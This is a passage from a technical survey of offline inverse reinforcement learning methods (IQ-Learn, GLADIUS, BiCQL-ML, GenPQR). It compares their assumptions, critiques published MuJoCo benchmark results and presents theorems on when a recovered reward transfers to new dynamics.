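A light penalty leaves the fitted policy nearly unchanged and selects the reward with the smallest average square from the shaping family. In the two-state example, if 71.1% of trajectories start in state 1, matching the expert's long-run share of time there, the penalty selects c ≈ 0.55, up to a constant. The estimated reward is then 0.45 for being in state 1 and 0.50 for moving right, when the true amounts are 1 and 0. Nothing about the expert supports this reward over the others in the family. A heavier penalty also worsens the fit, because it pulls all rewards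 towards zero and the policy towards choosing actions uniformly at random.

When outcomes are random, the learner introduces another error if it replaces E[V(s′)] with the value of the single logged next state. The squared term in φ then includes γ²Var(V(s′)), so the penalty pushes the values of possible next states together, as in the taxi rank example.

Kang and colleagues object that the Q from this kind of objective may not satisfy the Bellman equation, so computing a reward from it is invalid. Any bounded Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the reward that Q itself defines, but it may not satisfy the equation for a particular reward, such as one that is known to be zero for a given action. The objection is therefore sound for an economist who wants that particular reward, but has less force for someone who only wants a reward consistent with the expert's choices.

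ValueDICE (Kostrikov et al.) uses a related change of variables to match the expert's occupancy from logged data, and trains a policy without an explicit reward. Its auxiliary function estimates, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's occupancy and the expert's. Once the two occupancies match, this ratio is one everywhere, so the function contains no preference to recover. Park (2025) adds in *BiCQL-ML* that such ratio estimates become unreliable for state-action pairs outside the log.

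### Correcting the squared error

GLADIUS, Kang and colleagues' algorithm, keeps the squared Bellman error but subtracts the unwanted variance. The variance of V(s′) is the smallest possible mean squared error from predicting V(s′) with a single number, so GLADIUS trains a second function, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s′) and uses its squared error to estimate the variance.

It also needs an anchor action b, with known reward r_b, in each state. For a logged triple, the loss is

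−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = b] · { (r_b + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s,a))² }

The first term fits the expert's choices, which determines differences in Q. The rest determines the level of Q and applies only when the expert took the anchor action, because the reward for other actions is unknown and there is no error to compute.

1. Draw two batches of triples from the log.
2. Move ζ(s,a) one gradient step closer to V(s′), with Q fixed.
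3. Move Q one gradient step towards a lower loss, with ζ fixed.
4. Repeat, and at the end return the reward Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a).

At the taxi rank, ζ settles at 5, so the loss deducts exactly the surplus 0.81 and the next two states keep their values of 4 and 6. But the updates to ζ and Q have to stay in step. If ζ were stuck at 7, the deduction would be 4.05, and Q could lower the loss further by moving the next states' values away from ζ. When the dynamics are deterministic, the variance is zero, so Kang and colleagues drop ζ and train Q alone.

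The loss is not convex, so gradient descent could in principle stop at a poor solution. Kang and colleagues rule this out by proving a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which for a loss g with minimum g* is

½ ‖∇g(θ)‖² ≥ c (g(θ) − g*), with c > 0

Under this condition the gradient can vanish only at a global minimum. In the best case the theorem covers, the error in Q after T steps on N records has one part that shrinks like T^(−1/4) and another that shrinks like N^(−1/2). Halving the first part takes 16 times as many steps, and halving the second takes four times as much data. This error is an average over the expert's state-action pairs, so a large error on a pair the expert rarely visits hardly affects the average.

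The theorem requires the function class to contain the true Q. It also requires a network flexible enough to change its output at each sampled state and action independently of all the others, which takes at least as many parameters as there are distinct outputs. Kang and colleagues show that sufficiently wide networks meet this second condition with high probability, but the networks in their reward-recovery experiments had only two hidden layers of ten units. In the largest test, with 101 state variables, such a network has about 1,150 parameters if each variable enters as one number. Its training data contain up to 80,000 states, almost all distinct, with two actions each. The flexibility condition cannot hold there, so the evidence that GLADIUS works at that size is experimental.

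This flexibility also causes a problem when states are so detailed that some appear only once in the log. If the action logged in such a state is not the anchor, a sufficiently flexible network can always raise the likelihood by giving that action a higher probability. The loss then has no minimum at finite parameters, although the theorem assumes one. Smaller networks avoid this because they have to treat similar states alike, but the convergence proof doesn't cover them.

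### Conservative Q-learning

GLADIUS has no explicit safeguard against overestimating the value of actions outside the log. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar et al., 2020), introduced for logs with recorded rewards, lowers Q for actions in general while raising it for logged ones. Park's BiCQL-ML applies this approach to an inferred reward r_θ by alternating two steps.

In the Q step, the learner draws triples from all the available logs and minimises

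½ ( Q(s,a) − r_θ(s,a) − γV(s′) )² + α ( log Σₐ′ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a) )

where V(s′) comes from an older copy of Q that the learner updates periodically. The constant α sets the degree of conservatism.

The likelihood of the expert's actions depends on the reward only through Q, which Park holds fixed in the reward step. The likelihood's gradient with respect to θ is therefore zero, so Park can't use it to train the reward. Instead, Park trains r_θ(s,a) to predict Q(s,a) − γV(s′) on expert transitions. This regression has no double-sampling problem, because its target does not depend on θ and the best prediction is the correct average.

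The likelihood is still part of the objective, however. The expression in brackets after α equals −log π_Q(a|s), so the conservative penalty is the negative log-likelihood of the logged actions. Most of the fitting therefore happens in the Q step. This also causes a problem with supplementary data: if the log includes visitors who keep getting lost, the penalty raises the probability of their wrong turns along with the cabbies' choices. When the log contains only expert data, the penalty is a behaviour-cloning term.

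Alternating the steps also does not determine the level of the values. If a reward is defined from any Q whose softmax reproduces the expert's action frequencies, it already predicts Q − γV(s′) correctly, the average Bellman error is zero, and the likelihood is at its maximum, so neither step changes anything. If the reward network can represent the whole shaping family, every member is a fixed point of the algorithm, and the one reached can depend on the starting values.

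Park proves convergence to a unique answer by assuming that each round of updates brings any two reward estimates closer together. That assumption fails if the updates leave two different estimates unchanged, and adding a constant to every reward in one such estimate produces another. Park's proof that the expert is optimal under the learned reward also has a problem, because it sets the probability of the expert's action to one, and a softmax expert never chooses an action with certainty.

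### Classification followed by regression

It is simpler to fit the policy first and then estimate the values. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), with a method they call GenPQR. As with the broader anchors described earlier, the analyst chooses a reference policy μ and specifies its average reward g(s) in each state.

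The inversion formula gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. If the average of r(s,a) over actions drawn from μ is set equal to g(s), then −V(s) is the ordinary value of following μ with reward log π(a|s) − g(s). Evaluating this one known policy therefore gives V without a search over rewards.

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, log π̂(a|s).
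2. Start with any guess at Q_μ, the value of taking an action and then following μ. Use regression to predict log π̂(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σₐ′ μ(a′|s′) Q_μ(s′,a′) from s and a. Replace Q_μ with the result and repeat until it stops changing.
3. The reward is Q_μ(s,a), minus its average over μ in state s, plus g(s).

The repeated regression in step 2 is a standard offline method called fitted Q-evaluation. It avoids double sampling because the target stays fixed within each round. The equation has no log-sum-exp, so it is linear in Q_μ. The title's "few regressions" may be too low a count for a patient expert, because step 2 can take as many rounds as the inner loop of Rust's method, although the analyst runs them only once.

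Because the stages are separate, a poor regression in step 2 can distort the reward but cannot worsen the fit to the expert's choices, which depends only on the classifier. An analyst who wants a different reference policy can keep the classifier and redo only the later steps. The finite-sample bounds also have separate terms for errors in the policy and in Q_μ.

The choice of reference policy also affects which data the method needs. An earlier method, DeepPQR, learned the anchor's values only from anchor records and became unstable when those records were rare. GenPQR can learn from records of all actions, but like Hotz and Miller's method, it still needs good estimates along the path that μ would follow.

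Using the expert's own policy as μ avoids this, because the log follows the same policy. The analyst then has to know the expert's average reward in each state, perhaps from a separate dataset of states and outcomes. In the two-state example, these averages are 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. With them as g, GenPQR recovers the true reward, c = 0.

The theory assumes that every action has positive probability, that log π(a|s) is bounded, and that logged transitions lead only to states within the log's state distribution. The function class for Q_μ must also contain a close approximation to each round's correct answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the method to continuous actions by replacing action probabilities with densities.

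### Confidence intervals

The same decomposition can also be used to measure how precise an estimate is. In their work on efficient inference, van der Laan and colleagues estimate quantities that depend on the reward, such as the value of a proposed treatment rule. They use log π̂(a|s) in place of the reward, which is enough to compare policies in the original environment.

Computing a policy's value from flexible estimates of log π̂ and Q leaves a bias, because methods that smooth the data to reduce noise also smooth away some of the signal. Van der Laan and colleagues add a correction. For a fixed target policy π, it is the average over logged transitions of

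w(s) { [π(a|s)/π̂(a|s)] · [log π̂(a|s) + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s,a)] + π(a|s)/π̂(a|s) − 1 }

Here Q̂ and V̂ are the estimated values of following π, without an entropy bonus, and w(s) compares how often state s occurs under π and in the log. The term in the second square brackets corrects errors in Q̂. The final ratio minus one corrects errors in the estimated action probabilities, and averages to zero when those probabilities are correct.

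A one-step choice illustrates the last part. Suppose the expert picks R with probability 0.6, the classifier estimates 0.5, and the target policy always picks R. The true value is log 0.6 = −0.511, while the uncorrected estimate is log 0.5 = −0.693. Over the logged data, the ratio minus one averages 0.6/0.5 − 1 = 0.2. Adding this gives −0.493, which reduces the error from 0.182 to 0.018. With this correction, when the error in π̂ is small, the error in the estimate scales with its square.

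The method can therefore use flexible learners and still produce a valid interval. The error in log π̂ must fall faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of trajectories, and certain products of errors must fall faster than n^(−1/2). The error in the estimate of w can thus fall slowly if Q̂ is accurate enough. The analyst trains these estimates on some trajectories and computes the correction on others, then rotates the roles. The standard error comes from variation between whole trajectories, so the rows within a trajectory need not be independent.

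Van der Laan and colleagues tested the intervals in simulations with two state variables and four actions, repeating each simulation 300 times. For the value of a fixed policy with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 97.0% of the time. For an agent that re-optimises after losing some of its options, coverage was 94.3% with 10,000 trajectories but only 90.0% with 2,500. Chance would rarely produce a figure that low in 300 repetitions, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow in smaller samples.

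The intervals measure only sampling error. A larger log gives a narrower interval around the wrong value if the expert is not a softmax chooser, if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factor, or if the quantity of interest depends on an anchor and that anchor is wrong.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a different kind of uncertainty by learning a distribution of rewards for each situation. It compares the whole distribution of the expert's returns with that of the learned policy, using first-order stochastic dominance. Under this criterion, one distribution is better than another if it is at least as likely to exceed every threshold. The method also allows for attitudes to risk, which an average return hides. But a standard maximum-entropy expert cares only about the average reward. A fare that always pays 10 and one that pays 0 or 20 with equal probability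 lead to the same choices, so the log contains no evidence of the spread. Learning the spread requires assuming that the expert responds to risk, and the result depends on the form of that response.

### Assumptions and values outside the log

The table compares what the estimators require. All of them take γ as given.

| Method | What selects the reward | Actions | Coverage | Function class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
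| IQ-Learn | Penalty on the size of the reward | Finite or continuous | Expert's pairs, plus usable values at next states | Flexible Q; its form affects the reward |
| GLADIUS | Known reward of one action in each state | Finite | All actions in the states the expert reaches | Contains the true Q; outputs adjustable independently at sampled points |
| BiCQL-ML | Reward class and starting values | Finite in the formulas; continuous in the tests | Expert's pairs for the reward; all logs for Q | Updates must bring any two reward estimates closer |
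| GenPQR | Known average reward under a reference policy | Finite or continuous | Positive probability for every action; data where the reference policy goes | Nearly contains each regression's correct answer |
| Efficient inference | Nothing for policy differences; a known average for the reward itself | Finite | Action probabilities bounded above zero | Flexible, if errors shrink fast enough |

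Estimators without a dynamics model still have to extrapolate. In IQ-Learn, GLADIUS and BiCQL-ML, the soft value V(s′) adds up contributions from every action at the next state, including actions the expert never took there. Suppose a next state has ten actions, and the one logged action has a Q of 5. If the network estimates a Q of 3 for each of the other nine, V(s′) is about 5.8. If it estimates 6 for each, V(s′) is about 8.2. The likelihood tends to lower such overestimates at states where the log records a choice, but it has no direct effect at the last state of a trajectory, where the log records none.

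Since r = Q − γE[V(s′)], overestimating the value of the next state lowers the estimated reward of the action that leads there, if the Q of that action stays the same. For example, if the network overestimates the value of being in an unfamiliar district, a driver who heads there would seem to dislike the drive.

BiCQL-ML limits this error by lowering the Q of unlogged actions in logged states, but its reward network must still extrapolate to state-action pairs outside the expert log. GenPQR replaces the sum over all actions with an average over the reference policy μ, so it does not depend on actions that μ never takes. To recover the rewards of those actions, however, it still needs their log π̂, and the classifier may have almost no examples of them.

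In GLADIUS, ζ(s,a) must predict the next value for every action whose reward the analyst wants, not just for the anchor. Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS in a simulation of a manager deciding when to replace bus engines, where the log contained no maintenance records at mileages 9 and 10. It estimated the costs at those mileages as 8.50 and 9.36, while the true costs were 9 and 10. The estimates were fairly accurate because the cost rises linearly with mileage.

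With efficient inference, the interval widens when the target policy favors actions the expert rarely takes. If the target policy always takes an action that the expert takes 1% of the time, each record of that action gets about 100 times the weight it would have under the expert's own policy. If the expert never takes the action, the assumptions fail and the method can't produce a valid interval.

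## Benchmark results in simulated control

Most published tests of these estimators use simulated robots, because a simulator can score any policy against a true reward that the learner never saw. The simulator is usually MuJoCo, a physics engine. Its robots include Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs; Hopper, a single jointed leg; Walker2d, a pair of legs; and Ant, which has four legs. The true reward is mainly forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Hopper and Walker2d also receive one point for each step they stay upright, and their episodes end early if they fall. Half-Cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps.

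The logs usually come from D4RL, a public collection of robot data. Its random logs come from an untrained policy and its medium logs from a partly trained one. A medium-replay log contains all the data collected while training a policy to the medium level, and a medium-expert log combines medium and expert data. Researchers delete the recorded rewards, give the learner a small expert log and often a supplementary log, and run the final policy in the simulator. The score is the return, the total true reward per episode, averaged over training runs with different random seeds.

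The experts in these tests suit maximum-entropy methods. Zeng and colleagues trained theirs with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would work with an expert who doesn't choose actions by softmax.

### CLARE's own results

For their main comparison, Yue and colleagues drew 10,000 transitions at random from D4RL for each test and averaged the scores over seven seeds. The table shows their results for two of the four robots.

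| Robot | Transitions | CLARE | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 5,000 expert, 5,000 random | 1,113.7 | 123.9 | −86.7 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,000 expert, 5,000 medium | 4,888.6 | 2,957.7 | 2,375.0 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10,000 expert | 4,975.1 | 3,750.5 | 242.4 |
| Hopper | 5,000 expert, 5,000 medium | 2,135.0 | 2,049.8 | 947.0 |
| Hopper | 10,000 expert | 2,604.5 | 2,854.4 | 1,436.1 |

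CLARE had the highest score in 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and log, and IQ-Learn did best in the other, Hopper with expert data only.

CLARE's results are less impressive compared with the policies that produced the data. On Half-Cheetah, the medium policy scored 4,668 and the expert policy 10,749. CLARE barely beat the medium policy when half of its records came from the expert, and it reached 46% of the expert's score when all of them did.

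Choosing the uncertainty threshold by true score also helped CLARE. On Half-Cheetah with random data, the three thresholds that Yue and colleagues tried gave scores of 453, 1,119 and 849.

### Offline ML-IRL's results

Zeng and colleagues report results for "5,000 expert demonstrations". Their appendix equates 1,000 demonstrations with a single trajectory of 1,000 transitions, so the expert log contains five complete runs rather than 5,000. The scores below are averages over six seeds.

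| Robot | Supplementary log | Offline ML-IRL | Cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 |
| Half-Cheetah | Medium-replay | 9,237 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437 |
| Half-Cheetah | Medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 |
| Hopper | Medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 |
| Walker2d | Medium-expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 |

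The expert scored 12,175 on Half-Cheetah, 3,512 on Hopper and 5,384 on Walker2d. Behavior cloning and ValueDICE used only the expert log, so their scores repeat across the supplementary datasets. Offline ML-IRL also used the supplementary log, which held a million transitions in the medium case, so its lead over them comes partly from having more data.

On Half-Cheetah, the choice of supplementary log affected Offline ML-IRL's score more than the number of expert trajectories did. Replacing the medium log with the medium-expert one raised the score by about 3,600. Going from one expert trajectory to ten, with the medium-expert log, raised it by less than 500. This fits the theorems on gaps in the log, under which a modest expert log is enough to learn what the expert does, but learning the dynamics takes much more data.

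On Hopper with the medium log, cloning, ValueDICE and CLARE all beat Offline ML-IRL, but these differences could be noise. If the published ± figures are standard deviations, cloning's lead of 348 is about one standard error and ValueDICE's lead of 620 is about 1.7. By comparison, Offline ML-IRL's lead over cloning on Half-Cheetah with medium-expert data is nearly six standard errors.

### Why the CLARE scores disagree

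CLARE scores 4,889 on Half-Cheetah in one paper and 623 in the other. *OffSim* (Ahn, Baek and colleagues, 2025) later included CLARE in a comparison with seven seeds. The table shows CLARE's Half-Cheetah scores alongside the data used.

| Source | Expert transitions | Supplementary transitions | CLARE's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 5,000 | 5,000 medium | 4,889 |
| Yue and colleagues | 2,000 | 50,000 medium | 4,754 |
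| Ahn and colleagues | 10,000 | 10,000 medium | 4,770 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 5,000 | 1 million medium | 841 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 5,000 | About 2 million, half of them expert | 623 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 10,000 | About 2 million, half of them expert | 2,021 |

Zeng and colleagues blame the data mixture, in line with their objection that CLARE can end up imitating the supplementary policy. The supplementary log's share of the target does grow with its size. If 30% of the expert records are above the uncertainty threshold and all the supplementary records are below it, the supplementary log gets about 18% of the target when each log has 5,000 records, and nearly 30% when the supplementary log has a million.

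But imitating the medium policy would give a score of around 4,700, not 841, and imitating a log that is half expert should give a higher one. Yue and colleagues' test with 2,000 expert and 50,000 medium transitions looks much more like the failure that Zeng and colleagues describe, because CLARE scored about as well as the medium data. A large supplementary log also doesn't always hurt CLARE. On Hopper with medium data, CLARE scored 3,015 in Zeng and colleagues' test and 2,135 in its own paper.

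Tuning is another possible cause. Yue and colleagues found that the best threshold varies by task, while Zeng and colleagues used the official CLARE code and don't report tuning it. For their own method, Zeng and colleagues used policy-learner settings that earlier researchers had fine-tuned. But with medium data on Half-Cheetah, CLARE scored between 4,000 and 4,955 at all three thresholds in its paper, so a poor choice among them would not explain a score of 841 either.

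The expert logs also differ in how they were sampled, not just in size. Yue and colleagues drew individual transitions at random, so 5,000 of them come from many runs, whereas Zeng and colleagues used five whole runs. Having only five runs could make the expert's behaviour harder to learn, but behavioural cloning scored 4,472 when trained on the same five.

The tables themselves also appear to contain errors. Two of CLARE's Half-Cheetah scores are identical, down to the second decimal of the standard deviation, in Zeng and colleagues' tables for 5,000 and 10,000 transitions, which is very unlikely if the training runs were separate. In Ahn and colleagues' table, CLARE's score with only expert data is 4,975, the same as in its original paper, although that paper used half as many transitions. Ahn and colleagues say they trained all methods under identical conditions, but this score may have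 been copied from the original paper.

The low CLARE scores therefore remain unexplained. Someone could find the cause by starting from the mix of 5,000 and 5,000 and enlarging the supplementary log in stages, retuning the threshold each time. Until then, the ranking seems safer to rely on than the size of the gap. Offline ML-IRL scored higher than CLARE in all 15 of Ahn and colleagues' tests, although the margin was only 3 points on Walker2d with expert data.

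Cloning scores vary just as much between papers. With 10,000 expert transitions on Half-Cheetah, cloning scored 242 in the CLARE paper and 4,936 in Zeng and colleagues' tests, so a large improvement over cloning may partly reflect a weak baseline.

### Later comparisons

The 2023 scores of CLARE and Offline ML-IRL are no longer the best published. Ahn and colleagues report that OffSim scored 11,620 on Half-Cheetah with 10,000 expert and 10,000 medium transitions, compared with 9,468 for Offline ML-IRL, 4,892 for IQ-Learn and 2,426 for behavior cloning. OffSim scored highest in 13 of the 15 tests. Their paper is a preprint, and its main table gives no standard deviations.

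In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) tested their method, DistIRL, on simulated robot tasks modified to include an occasional random penalty, for example for running too fast. The experts were trained to avoid risk, and each method was given ten of their trajectories. Averaged over five seeds, DistIRL scored 3,469 on Half-Cheetah, close to the expert's 3,540. Behavior cloning scored 2,828, ValueDICE 1,259 and Offline ML-IRL 826. Wu and colleagues attribute Offline ML-IRL's low score to a dynamics model trained on data from policies indifferent to risk, so the test measures the effect of mismatched data as much as the quality of the reward estimator.

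On the standard robots, DistIRL scored 7,779 on Half-Cheetah, 3,411 on Hopper and 4,570 on Walker2d. The baseline scores in that table match numbers published by Zeng and colleagues, but some are mislabeled. The 623 listed for cloning on Half-Cheetah is their score for CLARE, and the 4,935 listed for ValueDICE is their score for cloning with ten trajectories. This error makes cloning look far worse than it was. Wu and colleagues report in a footnote that DistIRL reaches 11,239 on Half-Cheetah when it has as much data as Offline ML-IRL, which scored 11,231. The two methods are effectively tied, since the standard deviations are above 500.

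Park tested BiCQL-ML against cloning, ValueDICE and the adversarial imitation method DAC, but not against CLARE, IQ-Learn or Offline ML-IRL. Park presents the results as learning curves, without a table of scores. With one expert trajectory, BiCQL-ML did best on three of the four robots, and ValueDICE was slightly ahead on Half-Cheetah. With ten trajectories, BiCQL-ML matched or beat the others on all four. Park reports using 42 random seeds, compared with five to seven in the other papers.

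Park's scores are not comparable with the others, because Park trained the final policy with SAC on the fixed reward and counted environment steps, which suggests that the policy learned in the simulator. Learning there makes the task easier in one way, since the policy can try actions, but it also tests the reward more directly, since the policy can't do well just by staying close to a log.

### High scores without the right reward

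A policy can earn a high return under the true reward even if the learner never recovered that reward. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on Hopper with ten expert trajectories, behavioral cloning, which learns no reward, reached 92% of the expert's score, and ValueDICE, which has no explicit reward, reached 98%.

Policies trained on a wrong reward can also score well. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li and co-authors trained offline reinforcement learning algorithms on D4RL logs with false reward labels, which were either zero everywhere, random, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. On many datasets, the resulting policies still performed well.

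Li and co-authors attribute this to conservatism together with how people collect data. Suppose every reward label is zero and the algorithm assigns a reward of −10 to each step outside the log. At γ = 0.99, staying within the log forever is worth 0, while leaving it for good is worth −1,000. The algorithm therefore learns actions that keep the agent in logged states. If the log comes from a robot that runs well, those actions mostly make the agent run well too. Li and co-authors call this incentive a survival instinct.

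Part of each method's score in these benchmarks may come from built-in incentives rather than the learned reward. CLARE's policy update includes a term that favours logged actions, so with a reward of zero it would reduce to behaviour cloning with an entropy bonus. OffSim also has a term that pulls the policy towards the expert's logged actions. Offline ML-IRL's policy would still avoid states where its dynamics model is uncertain, even with a reward of zero.

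Some of Ahn and colleagues' results look like an effect of this kind. When they used medium data as the demonstrations, the learned policies often scored higher than the policy they were learning from:

| Robot | Demonstrator | OffSim | Offline ML-IRL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,789 | 3,089 | 2,866 | 2,846 |
| Walker2d | 2,825 | 3,980 | 4,062 | 3,285 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,035 | 5,274 | 5,270 | 4,982 |

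A maximum-entropy method that fits its demonstrator perfectly should match the demonstrator's return, not exceed it by 73%. The large gains are on the two robots whose episodes end when they fall. A plausible explanation is that the learned policies stay near commonly logged states, fall less often, and so collect rewards for longer. They could do this without learning anything more about the reward. One exception is Half-Cheetah, where episodes can't end early but Offline ML-IRL scored 7,677 when Ahn and colleagues added random data to the medium log.

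Offline ML-IRL's score of 7,641 on Half-Cheetah with a medium supplementary log is the better evidence that a learned reward contributes something. Cloning the five expert runs gave 4,472, and imitating the medium log would give about 4,700, so neither explains the result. The learned reward is the obvious explanation for why the policy did better than the behaviour in the supplementary log. But a reward that merely gave high scores to expert-like movements could have had the same effect.

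### Controls that would test the reward

The simplest control experiment is to replace the learned reward with zeros, random numbers or its negative, and retrain the policy with everything else unchanged. The difference in score would show how much the learned reward contributes. None of the score tables discussed here includes results from such an experiment.

Another control is to add a constant to every reward. On Half-Cheetah this shouldn't affect which policy is best. On Hopper it can, because falling ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step adds 100 to the discounted return of a robot that never falls and about 39 to that of one that falls after 50 steps. The bonus favors staying upright, while a penalty of 1 per step favors falling. If a method's Hopper score changes a lot after such a shift, the score may depend on an arbitrary constant in the learned reward rather than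 on what the expert valued.

A few published checks test the reward directly. Ahn and colleagues applied OffSim's Half-Cheetah reward to transitions left out of training. The reward averaged 0.9999 on expert data and 0.18 on medium data, almost the same as the averages on the training data. This shows that it generalises to new records from the same policies. But training explicitly required expert data to score higher than the supplementary data by a set margin, so a function that only recognised each record's source would also pass this test.

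Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the mean return that DistIRL estimates and the true mean return. This is closer to a test of reward recovery, but every reward in the shaping family would give almost the same correlation, and they do not claim to recover a unique reward.

Another test of DistIRL used a grid of 25 squares with a known reward. One goal gave a reliable reward and another an uncertain one, and a risk-averse agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. DistIRL identified both goals and found that the second had the more uncertain reward. Because the method assumed a risk-averse agent, the test doesn't show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

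Shaping leaves differences between policies unchanged, which suggests a more demanding test of the rewards learned for the robots. On Half-Cheetah, Yue and colleagues report scores of −505 for the random data, 4,668 for the medium data and 10,749 for the expert data, so the gap between random and medium is about 85% of the gap between medium and expert. If a learned reward is correct up to shaping and scale, its discounted totals on the same three kinds of data should give roughly the same ratio. A reward of 1 for expert behaviour and 0 for everything else would give a ratio of zero, even if a policy trained on it ran very well.

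## Theorems on when a recovered reward transfers

A learned Half-Cheetah reward that gave the right ratio of returns would rank behaviour correctly on that robot, but it might still fail on a Half-Cheetah with a stiff leg. Every reward in the shaping family gives the right ratio, but these rewards can have different optimal policies once the dynamics change. Whether the learned reward transfers then depends on which one the learner happened to recover.

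### The two-state example with the actions swapped

In the two-state example, action L led to state 0 and action R to state 1, each step that began in state 1 earned a reward of 1, and the log left one number, c, undetermined. If the actions are swapped, so that L leads to state 1 and R to state 0, an expert with the true reward would switch to L. An analyst who stored one of the recovered rewards as a table over states and actions must still plan with the same four numbers.

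In that table, L pays 0.9c less than R in both states. The soft value of state 1 exceeds that of state 0 by 1 − c, because both actions pay 1 − c more in state 1. The preference for L is therefore

Q(s,L) − Q(s,R) = −0.9c + 0.9(1 − c) = 0.9(1 − 2c)

| c | Where this value came from | Probability of R before the swap | Probability of L after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The true reward | 71.1% | 71.1% |
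| 0.55 | IQ-Learn's light penalty | 71.1% | 47.8% |
| 1 | Anchoring either action at zero | 71.1% | 28.9% |

With c = 1, the agent now prefers the wrong action as strongly as the expert prefers the right one, and its discounted total is 3.8 lower. For any c above 0.5, a planner that ignores entropy would always choose the wrong action, which would lower its discounted total by 9.

Shaping would still be harmless if the analyst could recompute it for the new dynamics. The shaping term is γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), and after the swap the expectation for L should use the potential of state 1. The stored table still contains the potential of state 0. Planning with it is equivalent to planning with a correctly shaped reward plus an error of

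γ ( E_old[Φ(s′)|s,a] − E_new[Φ(s′)|s,a] )

In the example, the error is −0.9c for L and 0.9c for R, so the preference for L falls by 1.8c. The analyst can't correct this because they don't know which part of the table is shaping.

Storing a separate reward for each next state keeps the shaping term harmless under new dynamics, as long as γ is unchanged, because the term then uses the potential of the state the agent actually reaches. But such rewards bring the further ambiguity that Skalse and Abate study, which matters more here than in a fixed environment. The two-state table would have eight entries, and the original log covers only four of them, since L never led to state 1 and R never led to state 0. After the swap, the agent uses only the four entries that the log doesn't cover.

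Random outcomes cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose waiting at a taxi rank leads to a short trip or a long one with equal probability. Payoffs of 0 for a short trip and 10 for a long one explain the driver's choices exactly as well as payoffs of 5 for both. If the share of long trips later rises to 80%, the first pair averages 8 and the second still averages 5.

### Observing a second expert

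Suppose a second log records an expert with the same reward in the swapped environment. If this expert picks L 71.1% of the time, 0.9(1 − 2c) must equal 0.9, so c is 0. Each log alone is consistent with a family of rewards, and the two families share only the true reward, up to a constant. If we treat the first log as exact, we can estimate c from 1,000 decisions in the second with a standard error of about 0.04.

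Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test for any number of states. They build a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each state in each environment. The entry is 1 if the row and column refer to the same state and 0 otherwise, minus γ times the probability that the row's action leads to the column's state. For the two-state example, the matrix is

| | Original, state 0 | Original, state 1 | Swapped, state 0 | Swapped, state 1 |
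|---|---|---|---|---|
| L in state 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| R in state 0 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| L in state 1 | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| R in state 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The first two columns generate every shaping term in the original environment, and the last two do the same for the swapped one. Each pair of columns sums to 0.1 in every row, so both sets of shaping terms include the constants and the matrix has rank at most 3. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Here |S| = 2 and the rank is 3, so the condition holds. For three experts to determine the reward up to a constant, a larger matrix built the same way must have rank 3|S| − 1.

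The second expert can also have a different discount factor. If this expert uses the original actions with γ = 0.5, the preference for R is 0.9c + 0.5(1 − c), so the expert picks R 62.2% of the time if c is 0 and 71.1% if c is 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that two experts with different discount factors in one environment determine the reward under the same condition that lets a single expert determine a state-only reward. The analyst has to know both discount factors.

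Analysts usually have only estimated dynamics, and a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues give a test for when each action's estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the most a matrix can stretch a unit vector. They show that the rank condition holds for the true dynamics if the second-smallest singular value of the condition's matrix, computed from the estimates, is larger than ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions. The test is hard to pass when the experts are patient. If both experts have the same discount factor γ, that singular value cannot exceed (1 − γ)√(2|A|), so ε must be below (1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 this limit is about 0.01, however different the two environments are.

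Many transfers don't require full identification of the reward. A new route plan, for example, doesn't depend on whether the cab driver enjoys sunshine, which no log shows. Rolland and colleagues derive the exact condition under which every reward that fits two observed experts gives the optimal policy in a particular third environment. The condition is that observing an expert in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further. Checking this also reduces to comparing ranks.

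They apply this to a 400-state model of a firm's investment, in which productivity varies randomly regardless of what the firm does. The matrix for two observed firms has rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The transfer condition still holds for a third firm whose productivity shocks are 15 times as large as those of the observed firm with the larger shocks.

A similar result holds for patience. Two experts with different discount factors in the same environment are enough to predict a third with any discount factor, if some action commutes with all the others. This means that taking it just before or just after any other action leads to the same distribution of states. An action that leaves the state unchanged, such as a cab staying parked, always qualifies.

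### Why exact conditions fail with approximate data

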